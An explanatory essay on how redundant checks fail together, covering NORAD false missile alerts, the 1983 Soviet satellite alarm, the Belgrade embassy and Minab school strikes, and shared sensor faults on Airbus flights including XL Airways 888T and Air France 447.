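NORAD continuously sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a chip failed in the multiplexer, the device that converted NORAD's results into messages, and random zeros turned into 2s, so a count of 000 could become 002 or 200.

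The fault was downstream of both the sensors and NORAD's analysis. NORAD's display received its data by another route, so it never showed the false missiles. NORAD's staff also had no screen showing what they were sending to everyone else.

On 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes, SAC still ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's screen later showed 2,020 missiles that BMEWS had supposedly detected. Twelve minutes after the alarm began, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed.

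Hart and Goldwater found that officers recognised the error from three clues: the sensors had detected nothing, the displays followed no logical sequence, and different posts were receiving different numbers, which had not happened in 1979. All the posts received their warnings from NORAD, so agreement between them would not have confirmed an attack. But they should have received identical reports, so the differences pointed to a fault in transmission.

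NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and it recurred on 6 June. Screens at three command posts showed incoming missiles within seconds of one another, but the counts differed. SAC's screen showed 2,000, Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020 and the Pentagon's showed only a handful. Engineers had installed software after the 3 June alarm to block such messages, but it failed, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

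Part of the response on 3 June followed from standard procedure, regardless of what anyone believed. Hart and Goldwater write that all the posts had concluded the data were false when the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. He did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the procedure for such a conference also required Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

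NORAD launched no fighters in June. The National Security Archive takes this as a sign that NORAD had learned something from November, and it may be right. A simpler explanation is that NORAD's own screens showed an attack in November but not in June.

### The satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet alarm started with the sensors. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight, at a time of high tension with NATO. The bunker's computer reported that an American missile had been launched, then four more.

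The usual explanation is that high clouds over North Dakota reflected sunlight towards Soviet satellites, and the system misidentified the light as coming from rocket motors. Checking the computer's report against the satellite data would not have exposed this error, because the satellites had detected something bright.

Petrov told his superiors that the report was a false alarm. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* summarises several reasons he later gave. He thought the United States would have attacked with far more than five missiles, he doubted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

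The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds, because radar could have picked up the missiles only minutes after the satellites did. At first, its screens would have been empty whether or not the missiles existed. The argument from numbers was available at once, but it relied on an assumption about American plans rather than on any sensor, and it would have led Petrov to dismiss a real attack with five missiles.

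*Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) cautions that episodes like the 1983 false alarm acquire convenient narratives over time, including the popular one that Petrov alone averted a nuclear war. Chatham House describes a more limited danger. A report of a real attack could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the chain of command to pass on a launch order, but someone would still have had to give that order.

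Soviet engineers later corrected the fault by cross-checking the satellites against one in geostationary orbit. That satellite also used infrared, but it viewed the Earth from a different angle. The false signal depended on the angles between the Sun, the clouds and the satellite, so a second viewpoint could provide an independent check even with the same kind of sensor.

### What each comparison can expose

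Duty officers can compare NORAD's processed report with the sensor data, and the satellite data with the radar data. Several lesser-known alarms help show that these two comparisons expose different faults.

On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon (Odom 1979, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*). The radar had actually detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two errors during tests the following March. A computer at a new Pave Paws site treated a simulated target as real, and a day later an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as real. Then, on 15 March, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines as part of troop training, and the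 estimated path of one appeared to reach the United States.

| Alarm | Source of the error | Would the processed report differ from the sensor data? | Would satellites and radars differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | Radar misread a falling rocket body | No | Yes |
| 9 November 1979 | Exercise data in NORAD's computers | Yes | No, neither detected anything |
| 5 March 1980 | Simulated target at a radar site | No | Yes |
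| 6 March 1980 | Test data from a satellite ground station | No | Yes, after some minutes |
| 15 March 1980 | Real missiles with an ambiguous path | No | Probably not |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Faulty chip in NORAD's message equipment | Yes | No, neither detected anything |
| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight misread by satellites | No | Yes, after some minutes |

The answers for the lesser-known alarms are inferences from where each error began. The March tests show that even "direct" data pass through a computer or a ground station, where test data can enter. Dual phenomenology would help in those cases because the same mistake is unlikely to affect a radar site and a satellite station at once.

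Looking for both satellite and radar detections does not help if officers see both on a display that comes from one faulty computer. An exercise can simulate both kinds of detection, and the two will match perfectly. Officers have to look at data directly from the sensors to expose such a fault.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that all 78 possible threats in 1979 were false, that 70 came from satellites and 8 from radars, and that each took five minutes to resolve. Two false alarms overlap if they start within five minutes of each other, in either order, which gives a window of ten minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so if the satellites' errors are unrelated to the radars', the expected number of overlaps is

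70 × 8 × 10 / 525,600 ≈ 0.011 a year

That is roughly one per century. But NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment might transmit false information two or three times a year. A third kind of sensor would make the overlaps even rarer, but it would not prevent any of those faults.

As the Soviet training launches show, two kinds of sensor can confirm that a missile exists, but not that its launch is an attack. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that a false alert could have had a worse outcome if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. If the chip had failed during the launches of 15 March, officers who checked the sensors would have found real missiles.

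Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data to be false and prevented any irrevocable reaction. But they also asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if stray false data had preceded it.

### Warning time and missing sensors

Waiting for a second kind of sensor takes time. The National Security Archive puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at 25 to 30 minutes from satellites and about 15 from BMEWS radars, so waiting for the radars to confirm it could use up 10 to 15 minutes, as much as half of the warning. Missiles from submarines near the coast leave far less time. An American radar system of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning of them. Gates also put the president's time to order retaliation at three to seven minutes.

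SAC dealt with this by responding to unconfirmed warnings, but only with steps it could reverse. In *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Brown defended this approach to Carter. He argued that bombers on the ground were vulnerable, so SAC had to raise their alert status on any missile warning, however unlikely it might later seem. Starting engines was a precaution and did not begin a retaliatory attack.

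That argument is fairly convincing for bombers, which can shut down their engines or turn back, but much less so for missiles, which nobody can recall. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include launching during an attack. Earlier safeguards had included confirming that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

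The rule also causes a problem when one kind of sensor stops working. Commanders must then either accept a single kind, losing the protection that the second provided, or keep requiring two and be unable to confirm a real attack. After the June alarms, SAC appears to have chosen a compromise. According to a talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC would not raise its alert level without either sufficient confidence from NORAD or direct satellite data, but it could use direct Pave Paws data if the satellites were down.

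Losing the satellites also makes it harder to disprove a false alarm. An article published by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, a Russian research centre, argues that the most important function of American warning satellites has so far been to assure policymakers that nobody has launched missiles.

Russia may have much less of this assurance. Headlines in the *Blog archive* of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project reported in March 2025 that Russia seemed to be down to three warning satellites, and in December that the satellite part of its system was "not in good shape". A few days later, another headline suggested that the satellites "may not be dead yet". An earlier academic overview, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the system could probably detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect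 individual launches. If such a system's satellites detected nothing, that would be good evidence against a report of a thousand missiles but poor evidence against a report of one.

### Repairs after 1980

NORAD first switched to a backup computer. Unlike the backup at Swanwick, it used completely different hardware and software, according to the Department of Defense, so it did not share the faulty chip or the program around it. The switch left NORAD without some displays it used for detailed attack assessment.

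The command posts also kept open a secure telephone line that staff could use to override false computer warnings, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the defense secretary. Calling NORAD was a good check in June, when its screens were correct, but would have been a poor one at the start of the November alarm, when its staff were looking at the same simulated attack as everyone else.

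*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes more lasting changes. NORAD built a separate test facility for $16 million so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system. It also added programs that checked each outgoing message against its source data, and a display that showed staff what they were sending.

NORAD also stopped testing its lines with blank attack warnings and began sending ordinary communications test messages instead. This inexpensive change may have been the best of them, because a stray 2 cannot appear on a screen as 200 missiles if the message has no space for a missile count.

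SAC also changed its procedure. Its duty officers had previously alerted the bomber force on any indication of an attack. According to Hart and Goldwater, under most conditions they now had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first.

Four years after its report, the audit office told Congress that NORAD had addressed the problems but false events continued, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*. Blair, writing in the early 1990s, also found that the warning system had kept failing after 1980, though those failures had not led to alerts like the ones in June.

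## Target checks that consulted the same outdated record

Officers who doubted a missile warning in 1979 or 1980 could look at data straight from the sensors. Planners choosing a building to bomb often work from records instead, and a record can stay wrong for years without any equipment failing.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 embassy staff. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav military procurement office, and that all its databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996.

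### How the CIA located the wrong building

CIA director George Tenet explained the error to Congress that July in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement. The CIA knew its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a guided bomb needs coordinates. The officer who had to find them used three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, none of which showed the directorate.

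According to the US government's presentation to China, published as Pickering (1999), *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, the officer next used the known addresses of two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti, wrongly assuming that house numbers ran in the same sequence on parallel streets. This method led to the Chinese embassy, some 300 metres from the intended target. Soldiers learn the technique for finding a rough position in the field, but Tenet said that nobody should use it to aim bombs.

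Three meetings at the CIA reviewed the proposed target, but nobody discussed how the officer had found it. The file carried no warning that the position was an estimate, so reviewers at the US military's European Command and the Pentagon assumed it was accurate.

### What the reviews had in common

The embassy's new address was in the phone book, American officials had visited the building, and a 1997 report contained the correct address. But nobody had entered it in the databases used for targeting. Tenet explained that these databases existed to catalogue targets, so embassies received little attention, and that their upkeep was often the first work to stop when resources were tight.

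The military also had a "no-hit list" of buildings it was not supposed to attack. According to Pickering, this list and the target databases "were not independently constructed", and the embassy's old address had been duplicated across them. Checking a second database therefore gave no new information about where the embassy was.

| Check | What it relied on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| European Command compared the target's coordinates with a database | Coordinates that a mapping-agency analyst had entered | They matched |
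| Reviewers searched for protected sites near the target | The embassy's old address, four miles away | No site found |
| Analysts examined satellite images | The building's appearance | No flags or seals visible |
| An intelligence officer questioned the location | Information the officer had seen a few years earlier | A correct doubt that did not stop the strike |

Tenet called the coordinate check circular. It could catch a typing error, but not a mistake in locating the directorate. Adding reviewers who used the same file would have helped little, and the same problem arises when AI agents approve actions based on the same evidence.

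The outdated address undermined the searches that should have caught the officer's mistake, though it did not cause the officer to choose the wrong building. Tenet testified that correct databases would have revealed the mistake, but this is true only because the building was an embassy. If the officer's lines had led to an ordinary office block, a perfect list of embassies would not have helped.

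Hamre (1999), the deputy secretary of defense, told Congress in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that senior officers normally asked whether a target was legitimate and what else a bomb might damage, but assumed that its location was right. He thought they would have questioned this location if the file had stated how the officer determined it.

According to the CIA testimony, one intelligence officer who had come across the proposal by chance did question it, remembering that the directorate was a block away. The officer telephoned the task force in Naples on 4 May and found supporting information that evening, but left for training without passing it on. Back at work on 7 May, the officer learned that the strike was planned for that night and called Naples again, but the bomber was already on its way. Staff in Europe said they had understood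 the officer to mean that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters.

This officer did not know that the building was an embassy, but doubt about whether it was the directorate would have been enough to stop the strike. That doubt came from a source that did not depend on the outdated embassy record.

Very little in the selection and review was automatic. A person located the building on paper maps, and people typed in the records, searched them and approved the strike. The bombs steered themselves to the coordinates and hit the building they were aimed at.

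### China's rejection of the explanation

Within hours of the bombing, China accused NATO of a flagrant attack with three missiles from different angles at an emergency meeting of the UN Security Council, according to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest* (1999). The American envoy, Thomas Pickering, presented the US findings in Beijing in June, but China rejected the explanation that the bombing was a mistake.

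Its suspicion had some basis. The embassy was hit because of an error in the only target that the CIA picked during the 11-week campaign, the Los Angeles Times reported in *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). Hamre said he knew of no other target, among more than 900 attacked, that planners had placed in the wrong building. The embassy also belonged to a major power that opposed the war.

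Inexperience explains part of that coincidence. The CIA did not normally assemble target files by itself and had no written procedure for doing so. In the American account, it was bad luck that the misplaced target turned out to be an embassy. Pickering argued that the United States had no motive, since it needed China's support in the Security Council to settle the war, and said investigators had found no evidence of a conspiracy or a rogue element.

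The American account is detailed, and it includes embarrassing admissions that a cover story could have left out. But the US government controlled the files and interviews it is based on, and Pickering conceded that some early public statements had been "confused and contradictory". If the government's investigation of itself was wrong, the dependency in the table may be wrong too.

### The school in Minab

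On 28 February 2026, the first day of a US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Amnesty International put the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers had died, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

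The Pentagon has published no findings on the cause. In October 2026 it still described its investigation as ongoing, although officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A UN-backed fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, but that finding does not establish how the school came to be on a target list or who checked it.

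The explanation that outdated data caused the strike comes from journalists and mostly unnamed officials. According to a March New York Times report on the military's preliminary inquiry, quoted in FlowingData (2026), officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school had once been part of the Iranian base next door, which the military was attacking.

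Bloomberg later interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises that investigation, the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images showed a wall between the school and the base by about 2017, and a football pitch and brightly painted structures a year later. Planners reportedly used images about seven years old that did not show the school. This account is hard to reconcile with the commercial images unless the planners' images were older or less clear than reported.

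An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a separate digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says this tool was not linked to the official target database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database.

CNN reported in July, according to Straight Arrow News, that the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were outdated, and three sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said that commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If they are right, the warnings worked and commanders overrode them, which would not be a common-cause failure. This and the account above could both be true, since a warning that a record is old does not show that a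 base has become a school.

Several of the later articles repeat Bloomberg's investigation, so their agreement adds little evidence. The New York Times, CNN and Bloomberg did their own reporting, though they may have spoken to some of the same people. All three describe an outdated record, and that part of the story seems fairly reliable. It is less certain how many checks relied on the record, and some checks may never have taken place. It is unclear whether Central Command carried out an optional review of the underlying intelligence, and officials told Bloomberg that no member of the military's civilian-protection teams had examined the site.

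### What the targeting software did at Minab

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines more than 150 data sources. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. According to The Decoder, Maven included Anthropic's AI model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these reports establishes that the software suggested the school.

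Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to spot outdated or conflicting intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Maven had also helped cut target preparation from hours to minutes. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

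This reliance on Maven is the best evidence for a shared-record failure at Minab. If Maven took its description of the site from the database, a planner has little more reason to trust the database because Maven did not flag a problem. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* notes that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on its own to attack the school. According to the published accounts, software helped gather data and rank targets, officers created the coordinates, and commanders approved the strikes.

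### Why missing entries are hard to catch

When a search for protected sites near a target returns nothing, the result doesn't show whether there are none or the database is missing one.

The searches failed because the move of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had left no entry at its new address. The embassy was still listed at its old address, four miles from the planners' target. Anyone who had visited the new embassy could have disputed that listing, but the planners had no reason to open an entry for a place so far from their target.

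Suppose that planners propose 1,000 targets, that five of them are really protected sites, and that a list omits one protected site in ten. On average, the list will miss half a site:

5 × 0.1 = 0.5

If a second list also omits one in ten, but its omissions are unrelated to the first list's, adding it cuts this figure from 0.5 to 0.05, whereas adding a copy of the first list doesn't change it.

Even the first figure is probably too optimistic, because the omissions are not spread evenly. A site that has recently moved or changed its use is more likely to be missing from the list, and may also be more likely to be targeted by mistake. At Minab, both problems could have arisen when part of a military compound became a school. The change made the military entry wrong, and any list of schools that nobody had updated would have lacked the new one. If the list omits four out of five such sites,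 four of the five protected sites in the example will pass, although an audit might still find the list 90 per cent complete overall. A second list would not help much if it was last updated in the same year.

### Repairs after the two strikes

After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the US government told its agencies to report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened, set up faster procedures for critical database updates, and promised to ask other governments where their buildings were. These changes should help fill gaps in the no-strike lists, but they would not catch an officer who mistook an ordinary building for the intended target, because ordinary buildings are not on those lists.

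As a remedy, Hamre suggested that the target file could describe how the planners had found the location, with stricter standards for city offices than for a distinctive site such as an oil refinery. This is a form of provenance, the record of where data came from and what it passed through. A reviewer who read "estimated from house numbers on other streets" would have had a reason to ask for better evidence.

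Neither Tenet nor Hamre proposed dating each entry or making a named person responsible for it. A named person might have helped at Minab if the analyst who noticed the school in 2019 had been required to tell them. Dates alone may not be enough. If CNN's sources are right, the military's systems already flagged old records, and commanders went ahead without resolving the warnings.

Re-examining a target before a strike helps if the error is visible. Recent images of Minab would probably have shown a playground. In Belgrade, analysts studied satellite images, but the embassy looked like an office building, and the planners needed someone who knew the city.

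Much of the work of making fresh target checks could happen before a war, because most buildings stay where they are. Once a war has started, the checks would take too long. The military struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. If a fresh check took half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or a little over six days for ten people working eight-hour days. Central Command once had a civilian-protection team of ten. According to ProPublica's reporting, which Straight Arrow News cites, officials had cut it to one person, though they later refilled some of the posts.

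Since the Minab strike, Palantir has added a Maven feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some. If the feature checks only the main database, it will find the same entry that misled the planners, but it might find the school if it can also search the tool that held the analyst's 2019 note.

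Some targeting experts would also compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps, The Decoder reports. Public maps do not take their entries from the Pentagon's database, so the comparison could reveal this kind of outdated record. But public maps can also be out of date, and an enemy could try to have a barracks labelled as a school. A mismatch would therefore be a reason for a person to recheck the target, as the experts propose.

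## Aircraft sensors that failed together and outvoted the correct one

An airliner's computers compare its main sensors with one another many times a second, whereas for years at a time nobody compared the targeting databases with the buildings they described. But two sensors with the same fault can still outvote a correct third, and ice can cause the same fault in two sensors at once.

On 27 November 2008, ice jammed two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320 on a check flight. The aircraft stalled and crashed off Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people aboard. Six months later, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. Its computers detected the problem and returned control to the crew, who stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died.

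### How three sensors vote

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face forward into the airflow. The air pressure in the tube is higher than the pressure of the still air outside, and the difference gives the speed:

airspeed ≈ √(2 × pressure difference / air density)

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A small vane on the fuselage measures it by turning with the airflow. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point, beyond which the air stops following the wing's upper surface, lift falls and the aircraft stalls.

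Airbus fits three angle-of-attack vanes to the A320 family. Each sends its measurement to an air data reference unit, which processes it for the flight-control computers. According to an interim report by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU (2015), on an incident involving an A321, a longer version of the A320, the computers that control the elevators average the three angles and reject a unit if its angle differs from that average by more than a set threshold. As long as they accept units 1 and 2, they use only those two for further calculations. Unit 3 helps to check the others and is otherwise a spare.

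Suppose that the true angle is 13°, that a frozen vane reads 4°, and that the threshold is 4° (an invented figure).

| Vanes frozen | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4° | 13° | 13° | 10° | Sensor 1 is 6° from the average and loses |
| Two | 4° | 4° | 13° | 7° | Sensor 3 is 6° from the average and loses |

The computers do the same arithmetic in both rows. If two vanes freeze at the same angle and the third correctly reads d degrees more, the wrong readings are each d/3 from the average and the right one is 2d/3 from it, so the right one always reaches the threshold first. The two remaining sensors then agree perfectly. Using the median would be slightly worse, because the median is itself one of the wrong readings.

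When two of an aircraft's three angle-of-attack vanes freeze in steady flight, their readings are correct at first and all three agree. Once the aircraft slows or manoeuvres, only the working vane moves, so it disagrees with the other two and looks faulty.

The original flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX could not be outvoted in this way, because it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

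### Flight 888T

XL Airways was about to return the A320 to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the lease required a series of in-flight checks. Two XL pilots flew the aircraft while an Air New Zealand pilot in the cockpit guided them through the checks.

Three days earlier, workers at Perpignan had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), by two investigators at the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, describes a test showing that a high-pressure jet could force a little water into a sensor's casing, enough to block the vane when it froze. The aircraft heats the vanes but not the inside of the casings, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA report.

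The two affected sensors were in matching positions on either side of the fuselage and had been through the same rinse and then the same cold air. They stuck at 4.2° and 3.8° between 15:04 and 15:06 UTC, at about 32,000 feet, according to extracts from the BEA's report in Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*. They stayed there for the remaining 40 minutes of the flight, and no alarm alerted the crew that they had stuck.

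One check was to slow down until the aircraft's stall protection took over. This protection limits the angle of attack whatever the pilot does with the sidestick. Airbus's manual specified 14,000 feet for the check, but an air traffic controller had refused to allow manoeuvres among ordinary traffic, and the crew had been improvising since. They began the check at about 4,000 feet, while approaching to land, without reading out the minimum speeds that the protection should have enforced.

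The speed display could not show the crew that the aircraft was getting too slow. It uses the present speed and angle of attack to calculate how far the aircraft can slow down. With the measured angle stuck at its cruise value, the displayed limits were always the same fraction of the present speed, so they moved down the scale as the aircraft slowed. At 15:44:58 the aircraft reached 107 knots, the true minimum for its weight. The stall warning sounded seven seconds later, at 99 knots and just over 2,900 feet.

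That warning came from sensor 3, which was working but could not trigger the protection. According to the BFU's description, the computers would have calculated the protection from units 1 and 2 whether or not they had formally rejected sensor 3 by then.

### What the crew of flight 888T could have done

The captain responded to the warning as pilots were taught to, with full thrust and the nose down. However, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, fully nose-up while the aircraft slowed. The aircraft then rolled from side to side, which made the air data units report different speeds. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the computers treated all three units as failed and switched to direct law, a mode with no stall protection or automatic trim.

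The pilots received a message to trim by hand, but nobody did. The captain did not reduce thrust for long enough to help. The nose rose to 57° and the speed fell below 40 knots. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

The frozen sensors disabled the protection, but the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft almost to a stall with very little height to spare. On an ordinary approach, they would probably have landed without learning that anything was wrong. David and Sartorius write that the pilots were "demonstrating - rather than checking" the protection. Someone checking a device has to decide beforehand what to do if it doesn't work. The crew would have known when to stop if they had read aloud a printed minimum of 107 knots, which the frozen sensors could not have altered.

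A discrepancy between two calculations of the aircraft's weight was also a clue to the fault. One computer calculated the weight from the angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. After the vanes froze, the results diverged, and a small display showed a message to check the gross weight, but the crew did not notice it.

### The same fault in a climbing A321

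On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 took off from Bilbao with 109 people aboard. According to the BFU's report, angle-of-attack vanes 1 and 2 froze at about 4.2° and 4.6° eight minutes into the flight. The effect was the opposite of the one at Perpignan.

The angle of attack at which the stall protection engages falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. At Mach 0.675 it was 4.2°, and the reading in the computers was stuck 0.3° above that. The aircraft was flying normally, but the two frozen vanes indicated that it was close to a stall. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute. The captain pulled the sidestick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet below where the dive began.

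During the recovery, the elevator computers rejected unit 3, the only one with a correct angle of attack. The aircraft's fault display then showed sensor 3 as faulty. Technicians on the ground suggested that the crew check all three angles and, if necessary, switch unit 3 off. The crew switched it off, saw no change, and switched it back on. The captain had to keep pulling on the sidestick for about 50 minutes to fly level.

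Eventually the technicians studied the angles and realised that the other two sensors might be frozen. The crew switched off unit 2. With unit 3 already rejected, this left the computers with one accepted unit, so they switched to alternate law, a mode with fewer protections, and stopped pushing the nose down. The aircraft landed safely.

The vote had misled people as well as the computers, at least at first. The technicians solved the problem by looking at the three values instead of the result of the vote. Two matching values are still suspicious if they never change while the aircraft climbs, turns and descends.

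Frozen vanes hid a real stall at Perpignan and indicated a nonexistent one near Pamplona, so it would be hard to make this kind of fault safe by choosing in advance which way the system should err.

### Air France 447

Blocked pitot probes are usually detectable. If ice closes the front of the tube while air can still escape through the drain hole, the pressure difference and the indicated speed both fall sharply. Three probes are unlikely to ice up at exactly the same rate, so their readings will probably differ.

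At 02:10:05 UTC on 1 June 2009, flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. According to BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the speed on the standby display also fell a few moments later. By the formula above, a reading of 60 knots corresponds to about 5 per cent of the normal pressure difference. The recorder did not store the speed on the right display.

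The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law. This was a sensible response because the computers had no reliable speed measurement, and it left the crew with an aircraft still flying level at a safe speed.

The pilot flying pulled the nose up to 11° in ten seconds, and the aircraft began to climb. His colleague said that they had lost the speeds and asked him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the climb continued. The left airspeed display recovered after 29 seconds and showed 223 knots. At 02:10:51 the stall warning, which had sounded briefly twice before, came on again and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back.

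About 15 seconds into that warning, all three displays showed 185 knots. The shared failure of the probes had lasted roughly a minute. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then started to fall.

By the time the captain returned, at about 02:11:42, the aircraft was sinking at 10,000 feet a minute, and its angle of attack was soon above 40°. The speed readings then became invalid again, and the stall warning, which apparently depended on a valid speed, stopped in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot later began to correct the stall by pushing the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28.

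Only the first item in the BEA's list of causes concerns the probes. The others are the destabilising control inputs, the failure to use the procedure for unreliable airspeed, the late and insufficient correction of the flight path, and the crew's failure to recognise the approaching stall and then the stall itself. Both co-pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but a planned exercise poorly reproduces an alarm at night in turbulence. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* includes a lack of training in hand-flying at high altitude among the causes.

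On flight 888T the computers kept using a false value, while on flight 447 they detected a disagreement and switched off some automatic functions. I prefer the second design, since a pilot who knows that a reading is missing can look for another one. The computers on flight 888T also switched off some automatic functions, but they did so after the stall had begun, when losing the automatic trim did the most harm.

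### Airspeed without pitot probes

Pilots can estimate their speed without measuring it. For a given weight, altitude and flap setting, each combination of nose attitude and engine power produces a known speed, which is listed in a handbook. The Lufthansa crew used this method in 2014 to confirm that their airspeed readings were correct. The crew of flight 447 also had usable attitude and engine readings.

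A computer can make a similar estimate from the angle of attack. In steady, level flight the wing's lift equals the aircraft's weight:

weight = ½ × air density × airspeed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends mainly on the angle of attack. If a computer knows the weight and the angle, it can solve the lift equation for airspeed without a pitot probe. A 5 per cent error in weight changes an estimate of 275 knots by only about 7 knots, because the calculated airspeed varies with the square root of weight. Errors in the angle matter more. If a wing produces no lift at −2° and is flying at 2.5°, a vane that reads one degree too high makes the same estimate about 26 knots too low.

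The weight message on flight 888T came from the same relationship between airspeed, weight and angle of attack, solved for weight instead of speed. The pitot probes were working but the vanes were not, so the calculated weight was wrong. An airspeed estimated from the vanes would have been wrong for the same reason. Such an estimate provides an independent source when the pitot probes ice up, but not when the vanes freeze, and the same weather could conceivably block both.

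### Which repairs remove the common cause

If workers cover the sensors before rinsing an aircraft, they remove the cause of the Perpignan failure. Covers might not have helped the Lufthansa aircraft, whose sensors showed no contamination, damage or defect that explained the blockage.

Better equipment makes freezing rarer. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France had identified pitot probe icing as a problem and begun to address it before flight 447, but the accident aircraft did not yet have the modifications. The European regulator, EASA, had decided not to make them mandatory. The US Department of Transportation lists several orders on the angle-of-attack sensors of the A320 family. One required flat plates around the sensors instead of cone-shaped ones, and another added an emergency procedure. A later rule superseded both and required airlines to replace certain sensors and test the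 heating of others.

Probes from different manufacturers are less likely to block in the same conditions. This reduces β, the share of failures with a common cause, but sufficiently dense ice crystals could still block every make. If two probes are of one make and the third is of another, conditions that defeat only the first make can still cause two wrong readings to outvote the correct one. Using three different makes would avoid this, but would require three sets of spare parts and an understanding of three sets of weaknesses.

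Software can check each sensor on its own as well as compare it with the others. Airbus introduced a check on the consistency or oscillation of each angle-of-attack signal on the larger A330 and A340, according to *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, from Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB. A similar check for signals that stay constant for too long could expose two frozen vanes even when they agree. It would have to avoid flagging healthy vanes in smooth cruising flight, when they hardly move.

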